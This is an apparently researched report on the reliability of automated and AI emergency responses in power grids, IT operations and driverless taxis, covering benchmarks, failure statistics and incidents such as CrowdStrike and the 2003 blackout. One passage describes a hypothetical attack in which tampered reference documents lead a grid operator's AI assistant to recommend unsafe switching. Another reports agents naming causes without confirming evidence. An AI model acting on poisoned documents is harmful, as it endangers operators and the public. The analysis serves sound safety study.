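The panel and NATS also disagreed about the shutdown. NATS argued that stopping everything was the safest choice, because the software could not determine whether one plan was bad or many were, and wrong data on a controller's screen is dangerous. The panel thought the software should have been designed to set the offending plan aside. Frequentis Comsoft conceded that, with hindsight, the backup should not have received a plan that had just stopped the primary. The primary and backup had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, which protect against broken hardware, but they ran the same program. Writing a second, different program is expensive, and NATS does so only for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio.

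### Training a controller on a simulated grid

A learned controller might handle cases that no engineer wrote down. In power grids, researchers have concentrated on overloaded lines. Operators can reroute power away from an overloaded line by switching other lines or rearranging the connections inside a substation. Even a small grid allows hundreds of such moves, and the possible sequences quickly become too numerous to check by hand.

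Most of these controllers learn by reinforcement learning on a simulator. At each step the controller receives the state of the grid, such as the load on every line, and picks an action. The simulator calculates the new power flows and returns a reward, for example 1 if the grid is still running and 0 if it has collapsed. Over many thousands or millions of steps, an algorithm adjusts the policy π, the mapping from states to actions, to increase the expected total:

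J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], for scenarios drawn from P

Here r₁ is the reward at the first step, T is the number of steps, and P is the range of scenarios in the simulator, with their probabilities. An emergency outside P adds nothing to J, so training does not directly improve the policy's response to it. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes a typical setup, in which some quantities vary within a chosen set and others stay constant.

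*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) recounts the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, held every year from 2019 to 2023. They tested how long each team's software could keep a grid running in a shared simulator. An early entry introduced a threshold below which the controller does nothing, and all later entries kept it. The winner of one 2022 contest used a method based on AlphaZero, a game-playing program that searches ahead through possible moves. The 2023 winners did not use such a search, and several entries with no reinforcement learning finished in the top three. The competitions showed that software can keep a simulated grid running by switching alone, but they did not show that learning beats well-chosen rules. Most of the successful learned controllers also relied on such rules.

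Zetto and colleagues tested controllers on a standard grid of 14 substations. They used 1,004 scenarios, each four weeks long in five-minute steps, and kept a tenth of them out of training. With no intervention, the grid kept running for an average of 10.5 percent of the period. With one basic learned controller, it ran for only 1.1 percent, so the controller's switching was far worse than none. With the best controller, it ran for 98.4 percent, although this figure averages the peak result from each of four training runs, which overstates the controller's performance.

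These are strong results for unfamiliar patterns of supply and demand on a familiar grid, but they don't cover other kinds of emergency. Zetto and colleagues found that a controller learned fastest when it received only the line loads, and that adding voltages and other measurements slowed it down. Leaving out those measurements makes sense for overloads, but a controller with no voltage data cannot respond to a voltage cascade, and this gap would not show up in its score.

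A power grid's layout changes every time a storm brings down a line, but research on controlling changed layouts is recent. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) claims to be the first study of whether graph neural networks, models that take in the grid's layout as a network of connections, can control layouts that were not in their training.

*Topology-Aware Reinforcement Learning over Graphs for Resilient Power Distribution Networks* (2026) used a simulated local network with 123 connection points to test a controller that reroutes power after outages. On three sets of 100 outages from outside the training data, its average score for energy supplied was between 0.68 and 0.73. The standard deviation was about 0.3, so the controller did very well on some outages and badly on others, which would matter more than the average to an operator deciding whether to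 trust it.

Results are more encouraging for models that only predict, which can evidently generalise beyond their training examples. *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) reports accurate predictions for most outages of a single piece of equipment that the model had never seen, and successful transfer from small grids to networks of up to 2,000 connection points after some retraining. Accuracy on most outages is good enough for a planning tool that an engineer will check, but not for a controller that acts alone.

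### How well AI agents find and repair faults

Researchers have begun to test how much an AI agent's flexibility helps with an unfamiliar fault. Nearly all the tests use computing faults, mostly in online services made up of dozens of small programs that call one another. These tests measure the reasoning in an incident response fairly well, but they involve no physical equipment.

Language models have quickly become better at finding the root causes of system failures. Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) gave them 335 failures from three business systems, with 68 gigabytes of logs and measurements, and asked for the root cause of each. In January 2025 the best entry, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 11 percent right. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 90 cases selected from eight public collections, including OpenRCA and its successor. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra,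 working through the coding agent Codex, each ranked a true root cause first in about 87 percent of them. The best method without a language model did so in 39 percent, and random guessing in 5.5 percent. The two studies score answers differently, so the rise from 11 to 87 percent exaggerates the improvement, which is still clearly large.

Bi and colleagues also compared agents that could investigate freely with agents that had to follow a procedure. On three mid-priced models, the free agents and a simple one-question method scored 65 to 77 percent, while the agents with procedures scored 16 to 53 percent. One case shows how a procedure can go wrong. A shop's shopping-cart service failed because the inventory service had become unreachable. The inventory service reported no errors, because no requests were reaching it.

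- One agent's procedure had no step for reading logs, so it never found the message that the connection to inventory had failed. It blamed the cart.
- Another agent followed failing calls from service to service. It also stopped at the cart, since a service that receives no calls has no failing ones.
- A statistical method looked for measurements that had risen. Inventory's traffic had collapsed, so that measurement came second to last out of 373.

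The free agents searched the logs, saw the refused connections and named the inventory service. This is decent evidence that agents are less brittle than fixed procedures, at least at diagnosis. But Bi and colleagues had screened out cases with several faults, incomplete data or trouble before the fault. This screening makes the benchmark fair but removes much of what makes real emergencies confusing.

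Agents score lower when the scoring is stricter. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026), a version of IBM's ITBench, has 59 incidents. An agent that misses any root cause scores zero for that attempt, and every false cause it lists lowers its score. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47 percent in May 2026. By late November, GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead with 56.2 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' running results page, *ITBench-AA Benchmark*. Agents that investigated for too long tended to list symptoms, or even traces of the tool that had injected the fault, as causes.

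After diagnosing a fault, an agent must also repair it. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on both steps in a running system. Of its 90 problems, 34 came from two older benchmarks, ITBench and AIOpsLab, and 13 involved kinds of failure that those benchmarks lacked. The table gives the share of runs in which both the diagnosis and the repair succeeded.

| Agent and model | Problems from older benchmarks | New kinds of failure |
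|---|---|---|
| Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 17.9% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 28.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 15.4% |

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the scores are out of date. The drop between the columns matters more, but it could have occurred because the new failures were unfamiliar to benchmark designers or because they were harder, with faulty hardware or several causes at once. Thirteen problems is also a very small sample. When Clark and colleagues added unrelated disturbances to the same problems, Claude Code's score on the new failures rose from 28 to 49 percent, which is hard to explain except as chance.

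Agents settled on the first plausible anomaly, and some ignored evidence of the real cause when they later found it. When a disk produced intermittent read errors, Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application in every run that the researchers examined, and never suggested checking the disk. Agents also struggled with retry storms, in which a brief overload delays requests, programs resend them, and the repeated requests sustain the overload after its original cause has gone. They found the bad retry setting, but no agent identified both that setting and the shortage of computing capacity that interacted with it.

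Agents often succeeded for the wrong reasons. In SREGym, 22 to 62 percent of wrong diagnoses still ended in a successful repair, sometimes because the agent kept trying things until one worked. Such trial and error is acceptable when the action is restarting a program, but much less so when it is opening a circuit breaker. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that in about 30 percent of cases GPT-5, now an old model, named the right cause without collecting enough evidence to confirm it. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a similar finding from OpenRCA 2.0. A lucky diagnosis counts as a success on a benchmark but gives no reason to expect that the agent will handle the next fault correctly.

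It is unclear how far better models will correct these problems. Yun, Lee and colleagues sorted the failures in 1,675 OpenRCA runs, across five models, into 12 types. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) notes that the most common types appeared in both stronger and weaker models, and that better prompts alone did not remove them. Bi and colleagues found large gains from stronger models. They tested more recent models, so their results are probably the better guide to current accuracy.

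There is much less evidence on power grids. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent that takes a line out of service in a simulator, finds excessive voltage at two points, lowers the settings of some generators and recalculates until no violations remain. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026) asked six language models to rank possible faults by how badly they would destabilise a grid and to test remedies in a simulator. Each model had ten runs. Two models completed the work in all ten, two did so in nine, one did so in seven and one never finished. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026), which tests the search for dangerous pairs of simultaneous outages, found that agents also differed in whether they submitted an answer and whether they wasted simulator runs on repeat checks. These engineering studies gave agents time to think and a simulator to correct mistakes, and none put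 an agent in charge of a grid that was already failing.

### Why testing cannot settle the matter alone

Suppose a response fails with probability p each time an emergency calls on it. The chance that it survives n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below p, a tester needs this chance to be at most 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

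Showing with 95% confidence that an automated response fails no more than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 47,000. Even a country that had a severe grid emergency every month would need 2,500 years to have 30,000 of them.

The same formula gives the most that a perfect score could prove:

| Trials, all successful | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
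|---|---|
| 13 (SREGym's new kinds of failure) | About 1 in 5 |
| 59 (ITBench-AA) | About 1 in 20 |
| 90 (Bi and colleagues' cases) | About 1 in 30 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 15 million (NATS's flight plans) | 1 in 5 million |

NATS processed the 15 million plans in the last row in about five years, so 5 million plans take about 20 months. Five years without a failure therefore could not rule out a shutdown every 20 months. Even that assumes the plans were independent trials, but many of them repeated the same routes. Severe grid emergencies pose the opposite problem. They differ so much that success in one is weak evidence of success in the next, and it is doubtful that they share a single p.

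Human operators could not pass this test either, and nobody requires them to. But operators differ from one another, so a whole profession seldom shares one person's blind spot, whereas every installation of a program has the same blind spots.

Engineers can find faults in fixed rules by reading the code as well as by testing it. Someone who compared NATS's code with its design document could have noticed the missing logic without processing any flight plans. Nobody can yet check a neural network this way, so learned models depend more on testing, which is the weaker method for rare events.

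### Do simulation and better models close the gap?

A simulator could run in days 30,000 emergencies that would otherwise take 2,500 years to occur. Simulation is particularly good at producing combinations of faults. SREGym's tools can inject 47 basic faults into 139 services, with 3,623 sensible pairings of fault and service. Combining any two of these gives more than 6 million test cases, far more than anyone would write by hand. A generator that mixed duplicate waypoint codes into random flight plans would probably have exposed NATS's fault before the software went into service.

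A simulator cannot contain a kind of fault that its designers left out, however. Let q be the share of real emergencies that fall outside its range. The overall failure rate is then

p = (1 − q) × p_inside + q × p_outside

Simulated trials can bring an automated response's failure rate close to zero in the range of situations they cover, but they don't change how often it fails outside that range. Suppose, for illustration, that one emergency in 100 is outside the range and the response fails in half of those. The overall probability of failure is then at least 1 in 200, even if the response handled a million simulations perfectly. Nobody knows what share of a real power grid's emergencies would fall outside the range.

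Better models could lower p_outside, and this seems the stronger reply. An agent that can investigate freely has some chance of handling a fault that nobody simulated, while a fixed rule would handle it only by luck. The best ITBench-AA score rose by nine percentage points in six months. But if q is 1 in 100, p_outside would have to fall below 1 percent to bring the overall rate under 1 in 10,000. The spring 2026 agents failed on more than 70 percent of SREGym's new kinds of failure. Current models would surely do better, but reaching 1 percent would take an enormous improvement.

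Rapid improvement in models also complicates testing, because thirty thousand successful trials are evidence about the version that ran them. A better model may succeed more often on average and still fail at something the old one handled, so the operator has to repeat much of the testing after installing it.

Stronger models behave more consistently. Bi and colleagues ran two models three times on every case. The weaker one, GPT-6 Luna, succeeded in some runs and failed in others on about a third of the cases, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so on only 7 or 8 percent. But Sol's agents missed roughly a tenth of the cases in all three runs, and a second copy of Sol, installed as a backup, would probably have missed most of those too.

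## How can automatic responses spread a fault?

Automatic responses spread a fault when many systems react to it in the same way at the same time, even if each response is sensible by itself. A data centre may protect its computers by switching to its own generators when the grid's voltage dips, but if every data centre in a district does so at once, the grid suddenly has far too much power. A response can also worsen the condition that triggered it, as in Spain, where each power plant that disconnected raised the voltage for the rest. And if every site runs software from one supplier, a single mistake by that supplier can stop them all, even when nothing is wrong with the physical system.

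In a common-cause failure, several components fail because of something they share, such as a setting, a program or a power supply. Such a failure can also set off a cascade.

### The same number of errors, a very different risk

Suppose 100 controllers each protect one substation, and each makes the wrong decision in 1 percent of emergencies. On average, one controller errs per emergency, whether the controllers are independent designs or copies of one design that receive the same input. Independent controllers rarely err in large numbers at once, but the copies all err together in 1 percent of emergencies.

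| Outcome in one emergency | 100 independent controllers | 100 copies of one controller |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors | 1 | 1 |
| No controller errs | 37% | 99% |
| Ten or more err | About 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |
| All 100 err | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1 in 100 |

Copies of the same automated system tend to make errors together, so far more emergencies pass without any error than if the systems differed. Copies are therefore better where one error does as much harm as a hundred. They are a worse choice for power grids, where operators plan for the loss of any one large component, so the grid can absorb a few errors but not a hundred.

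Real controllers fall somewhere in between. A common approximation, the beta-factor model, assumes that a share β of each controller's failures comes from a cause common to all of them. If each controller fails with probability p, then

P(all fail together) ≈ β × p

If p is 1 percent and β is 10 percent, all 100 controllers fail together in about one emergency in 1,000. That is a tenth of the rate for exact copies but vastly higher than the rate for independent designs, so even a small overlap accounts for nearly all the risk of a total failure.

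### Perrow's normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents of this sort are bound to happen in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. A system is interactively complex if its parts affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled if one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that nobody can intervene. Perrow thought that small failures in such a system will eventually combine in an unexpected way and spread before anyone understands them. An extra safety device may not help, because it is one more part that can interact with the others. Automating a response usually tightens the coupling, because it removes the delay in which a person might have noticed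 something odd.

Critics mainly object that Perrow's normal accident theory is hard to test. He gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, so it is easier to call an accident "normal" afterwards than to predict one. Andrew Hopkins made this criticism in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999), and later argued that even Three Mile Island resulted from ordinary management failures, including warnings that nobody acted on. Researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few accidents. They credited training, redundancy and constant attention to small errors.

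Two failures in July 2024 mostly support the critics. Both faults spread too fast for anyone to stop them, as Perrow would expect, but an engineer could have found each problem beforehand by comparing the right two documents.

### How 1,500 megawatts of demand vanished

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester (a device that protects equipment from voltage surges) failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia and caused a permanent short circuit. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's main grids, investigated the incident. Its *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes how two automatic schemes interacted.

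The utility had set the line to reclose up to three times at each end. Because the damage was permanent, each attempt caused a new short circuit, and the voltage nearby dipped to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. Relays cleared every fault correctly within 66 milliseconds.

The data centres had their own protection, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) that runs the computers on batteries during a dip and normally returns them to the grid once the voltage recovers. Many data centres also counted the dips and, typically after three within a minute, switched to backup power and stayed there. The NERC slides in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (Bauer, 2025) call this "3 strikes you're out". The last column below applies this rule to NERC's timings, assuming that the count covers the previous 60 seconds.

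| Seconds after the first dip | Event on the line | Dips in the past minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The arrester fails | 1 |
| 0.5 | Both ends reclose together | 2 |
| 15.9 | One end recloses again | 3: data centres leave the grid |
| 21.3 | The other end recloses again | 4 |
| 76.2 | The first end makes its last attempt | 2 |
| 81.7 | The other end makes its last attempt | 2 |

About 1,260 megawatts of demand disappeared at the third voltage dip and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 megawatts, all from data centres, and the utility's equipment disconnected none of it. If the utility had allowed only one attempt at reclosing, there would have been only two dips.

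Staff had to reconnect each site by hand because the counting scheme couldn't do it automatically. Some sites also had a UPS that uses a flywheel and a diesel engine instead of batteries, and that type typically needs a manual transfer too. Manual reconnection presumably made sense to the designers, because three dips in a minute suggest a grid in trouble and a diesel generator can run the site while somebody checks. Automatic reconnection could also have disturbed the grid again by bringing back 1,260 megawatts of demand at once.

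The grid coped well. Its frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 cycles a second and settled in about four minutes. Local voltage rose to 7 percent above normal, and operators brought it down by disconnecting capacitors, which supply reactive power. But grid planners had prepared for suddenly losing large power plants, not this much demand.

### A larger loss, and slow rules

The same area had a much larger event two years later. According to PJM, which runs the grid there, a line failed at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026 and data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts disconnected from the grid. This raised the voltage, which led data centres drawing another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. The same mechanism operated in Iberia, except that power plants disconnected there instead of customers. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of the two preliminary figures. PJM brought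 supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes and saw no significant effect on reliability.

Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that data centres are too sensitive and disconnect too early. Shalin Savalia, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues instead in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that companies copied the same designs from campus to campus without anyone coordinating them with the utilities' reclosing. Savalia says that no individual setting was wrong. This explanation fits 2024 well, when most of the demand disconnected at the third dip. Sensitivity may have mattered more in 2026, because PJM describes a single fault, with no repeated dips to count. Savalia's industry has an interest in the question, but the article concludes that the industry should abandon schemes that count dips.

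NERC has so far relied mostly on advice. Its January 2025 review advised grid companies to model how large customers react to faults, consider those customers when setting automatic reclosing, and agree on how fast they may reconnect. Another NERC review (2026) covered cryptocurrency mines that cut their demand during correctly cleared faults. In May 2026 NERC issued its strongest kind of alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It lists seven "essential actions", such as collecting data centres' protection settings, testing new sites at 10 percent above and below normal voltage, and installing fault recorders. Grid companies had to report on their progress by 3 August, but they faced no penalty for doing nothing. The alert did not go to data centres because NERC's standards did not cover them.

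Binding rules are now close. On 16 July 2026, six days before the larger event, the federal energy regulator's order *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (FERC, 2026) gave NERC until 31 December to file standards. One of NERC's drafts (2026) deals with coordinating data centres' protection systems with the grid's. The drafts passed a final industry ballot in October and would apply to sites of 50 megawatts or more on lines of at least 100 kilovolts, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). NERC and PJM each sent proposals to the regulator in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

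NERC's first standards will not specify how deep or how long a voltage dip a data centre must tolerate before it may disconnect, although these are the most important limits. PJM expects NERC to add them in 2027. Meanwhile, PJM (2026) has proposed its own limits, which would apply from 16 January 2027 and give existing sites at least a year to comply. Texas has had such rules since August 2026.

### One file, 8.5 million crashed computers

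On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file. Microsoft estimated that it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines, banks and hospitals lost systems they depended on, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, detects and blocks attacks on the computer where it is installed. To keep up with new attacks, the company sends out small files of detection rules, which it calls Rapid Response Content, without changing the program itself. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two numbers:

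1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20 values.
2. In testing and in the first live rules, field 21 contained a wildcard, which matches anything. Falcon therefore never looked for the missing value.
3. On 19 July a new rule asked for something specific in field 21. The software that validates new rules also assumed 21 values, so it approved the rule.
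4. Falcon tried to read a 21st value and read past the end of the list. It had no check that the value existed.
5. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed the whole computer.

A simple check on the length of the list would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added one within a week. A staged release would have limited the damage even without that check, but CrowdStrike did not stage releases of these files, so the new file went to customers everywhere. The company withdrew it after 78 minutes. If the release had started with 1 percent of customers, it might have crashed about 85,000 computers in that time instead of 8.5 million.

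Releasing a rule in stages leaves customers who are still waiting for it unprotected from the attack it was written to detect. The wait would have been short here, because computers began crashing within minutes and a short first stage would have been enough to reveal the fault. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages and lets customers choose when to install them.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Many crashed again while starting up, before they could download the correction. Technicians had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand, and encrypted machines often needed a recovery key first. About 99 percent of the affected product's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the crashes.

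CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that computers running Linux or macOS do not use the file and kept working. An organisation that used several operating systems therefore kept some of its computers running, while one that had standardised on Windows and Falcon could lose nearly all of them.

### Will shared AI models make this more likely?

Neither event involved a failure of AI. The data centres followed fixed rules, and CrowdStrike describes the faulty content as separate from its AI detection. The events show that shared settings and software can fail everywhere at once, but the claim that shared AI models will make such failures more common is still a projection.

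Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), of Australia's national science agency, warn in *SoK* that organisations that look independent may rely on the same models, data sources, cloud services and updates. In their main example, which is hypothetical, a grid operator uses a supplier's AI assistant to diagnose incidents. An attacker tampers with the documents that the assistant consults, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a hurried operator accepts it. Other tools then reuse the same wrong information. CrowdStrike has already shown how one supplier's update can reach many organisations, but it is untested whether an AI system would give the same bad advice at many sites and whether people would follow it.

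The direct evidence that AI models share errors comes only from tests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. A second model from another supplier may therefore be less independent than it seems.

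There is no case on record in which separate operators of critical infrastructure failed together because they used the same AI model. The closest event is probably the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when many of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled in the streets, but those taxis all belonged to a single fleet. The lack of recorded cases is only weak reassurance, because few operators of critical infrastructure let AI act on its own.

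Two AI agents built on one model may have different instructions, tools and local data, so they will not always make the same mistake. This variation should reduce the danger, but only if some of the agents get the right answer, and even the best fault-finding agents missed some test cases on every attempt.

Better models could lower the risk of a joint failure even as their errors become more alike. Suppose a weaker generation of models fails in 10 percent of emergencies, and β, the share of those failures that affects all the models at once, is 30 percent. Joint failures then occur in about 3 percent of emergencies. If a stronger generation fails in only 1 percent, joint failures fall to 0.9 percent even with β at 90 percent. These figures are invented, but they show that risk does not necessarily rise with correlation. The calculation assumes that emergencies arise by chance, but an attacker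 could search for an input that defeats a widely used model and then use it against every operator that relies on that model on the same day.

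## What happens when the machine hands the problem to a person?

In a handover, an automated system passes control or a decision to a person, who often needs longer to understand the problem than the emergency allows. Taking over well requires situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. People who have only been watching a system tend to have less of this awareness than people who have been running it.

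A handover can also fail before anyone starts to think about the problem. In the North American blackout of 2003, operators did not know for more than an hour that their alarms had stopped working. In San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis sent requests for help faster than staff could answer them.

### Why taking over is hard

An operator who runs a system by hand keeps learning about it. Someone who connects a reactor and watches the voltage barely move knows that the grid is behaving oddly. An operator who supervises automation sees the same figures but has less reason to think about them. At the handover, this operator has to work out what the machine was doing, why it stopped and what has changed since, while the emergency continues. The machine has also used up some of the time available to respond.

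The cases that reach a person are also harder than average. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate what they can and leave people the rest. If software solves 95 faults out of 100, the operator gets the five it couldn't solve, and may have to deal with the effects of its failed attempts. The operator may also be out of practice.

Driving simulators give some idea of how long a handover takes. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took over after about 2.7 seconds on average, and more slowly if they had been using a handheld device. But *Transition to Manual* (Merat and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds before their steering became stable. A test that measures only the first reaction therefore makes handovers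 look safer than they are. Control-room operators usually have more time than drivers, but they have to understand a much larger system.

### What the experiments found

The classic experiment is *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995). Participants made decisions in a simulated car-navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that gives advice by following written rules. The experiment compared five levels of automation: the person decided alone, the system gave advice, the system acted if the person approved, the system acted unless the person vetoed it, or the system decided alone. Then the expert system failed, and participants had to continue without it.

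People who had worked with the automation took longer to decide after it failed. They had noticed the basic facts about as well as people working by hand, but they understood less of what the facts meant. Those who had kept more control lost less situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the main cause of this loss was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it. If so, showing operators more data will not help much, because they already notice the basic facts.

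One experiment on car navigation is a thin basis for designing a control room. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, therefore combined 18 experiments that had compared different degrees of automation. They looked at four outcomes:

| Outcome | Effect of more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | Clearly better |
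| Workload while the automation works | Lower, but the pattern is weaker |
| Performance after the automation fails | Worse |
| Situation awareness | Worse |

The harm was most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. An alarm system that only sorts and explains faults should therefore reduce the operator's awareness less than one that also picks the remedy. Onnasch and colleagues described a direct trade-off in which a designer can favour routine performance or performance after a failure, but not both. The right choice depends on how often the automation fails and how much damage a bad handover does. If failures are rare and mild, more automation is better even though people handle each failure worse.

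Later work has challenged the idea that this trade-off is universal. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and found no such trade-off. They doubted that results from simplified laboratory tasks apply to trained crews doing complex work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested what happens when automation fails. Trained crews are closer to the people who would take over in a real incident, but one null result in a simulator cannot show that the trade-off is absent elsewhere.

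People can stay aware of their surroundings while a machine is in control. De Winter and colleagues (2014) reviewed studies of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving. They found that drivers with automation could be more aware than manual drivers if they had a reason or an instruction to look for things, but became less aware when they turned to other tasks. How people use the attention that automation frees seems to matter as much as the automation itself.

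None of these studies used AI agents. Unlike a relay or an autopilot, an agent could summarise what it has observed and tried. This would make handovers easier only if the summary were accurate and the operator had time to read it.

### The alarms that stopped without warning

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut off power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. It began in Ohio, in the area of the utility FirstEnergy. FirstEnergy's operators relied on fixed-rule software to sound an alarm whenever a line tripped or a reading passed a limit. That afternoon the software stalled while processing one event, and later events piled up behind it. The operators got no warning that the software had failed, so they saw no alarms, just as on a normal day.

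The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) reconstructed the sequence of events in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada*.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working, without any warning |
| 14:27 | A 345-kilovolt line shared with a neighbouring utility, AEP, trips and recloses |
| 14:32 | AEP phones to ask about it; FirstEnergy's operators have seen no alarm |
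| 14:41 | The server running the alarm software fails, and a backup takes over |
| 14:54 | The backup fails too |
| 15:05 | A 345-kilovolt line, Chamberlin–Harding, touches a tree and trips |
| 15:08 | Computer staff finish restarting the main server, but the alarms still do not work |
| 15:32 | A second major line, Hanna–Juniper, trips |
| 15:41 | A third, Star–South Canton, trips |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working |
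| 16:05 | The Sammis–Star line trips, and the failure starts to spread uncontrollably |
| 16:13 | The cascade is essentially over |

The backup server failed because the system transferred the alarm program to it while the program was still stalled. British air traffic control's backup failed for much the same reason 20 years later.

The computer staff knew about the server failures from automatic messages. They restarted the server and saw that its programs were running, but did not ask the control room whether alarms were appearing again. The operators could have told them, but did not know there was anything to check.

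For 88 minutes, the operators believed the grid was healthy. They got hints, mostly in phone calls from neighbouring utilities and others who could see the effects. But callers sound mistaken when they describe a problem that does not appear on the operator's own screen. The operators had to stop trusting their own system before they could make sense of the calls, which is harder than responding to an alarm.

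By 15:42 the operators had about 24 minutes left before the Sammis–Star line tripped. The task force found that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron in that time could have prevented the wider blackout, but that is a drastic step for someone who believed a few minutes earlier that nothing was wrong. The line's relay then disconnected it because of very high current and low voltage, although there was no short circuit.

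The alarm failure was only one cause of the blackout. FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines, so three major lines failed while carrying less than their rated load. As a second safeguard, the Midwest Independent System Operator, which oversaw the region's grid, had a program that estimated the state of the grid every five minutes, but an analyst had switched off the automatic runs to fix a problem and forgotten to switch them back on. Working alarms would not have prevented the first line failure, but they would have given the operators an hour to deal with it before the cascade began.

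An AI tool that filters alarms can also stop working, or start discarding the wrong alarms, while its screen shows nothing unusual. Operators would have even less reason to suspect a fault if the tool's whole purpose were to show them fewer alarms.

### Driverless taxis waiting for an answer

During a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, too many Waymo cars requested human help at once. A fire at a substation had cut power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights were dark. Waymo's cars, which rely heavily on learned models, treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. In some cases the car also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed, and it waits for the reply.

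These workers start with less situation awareness than a pilot or a grid operator. They answer requests as they come in rather than watching the cars continuously, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Each request is a new handover and may involve a street corner the worker has never seen.

Most of the crossings went well. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Waymo (2026) told the state's Public Utilities Commission that there was no notable trouble for the first few hours after noon. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests for human help rose far above their usual level and replies slowed. Cars waiting for replies stood at intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service and began to park or recall its cars.

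Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96 percent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest somebody had to fetch it. Waymo cautions that the count includes stops caused by ordinary traffic or other drivers. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) mistook the number of stops for the number of cars when it later wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

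The clearest account of the harm comes from the city, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). It identifies three cases in which Waymo cars got in the way of the fire department:

- Shortly after 2:18 p.m., firefighters arriving at the burning substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic. They had to move it so that other crews could get through.
- An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
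- At about 5:43 p.m., dispatchers asked Waymo to move a car that was blocking a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Ten minutes later, a dispatcher was still on hold.

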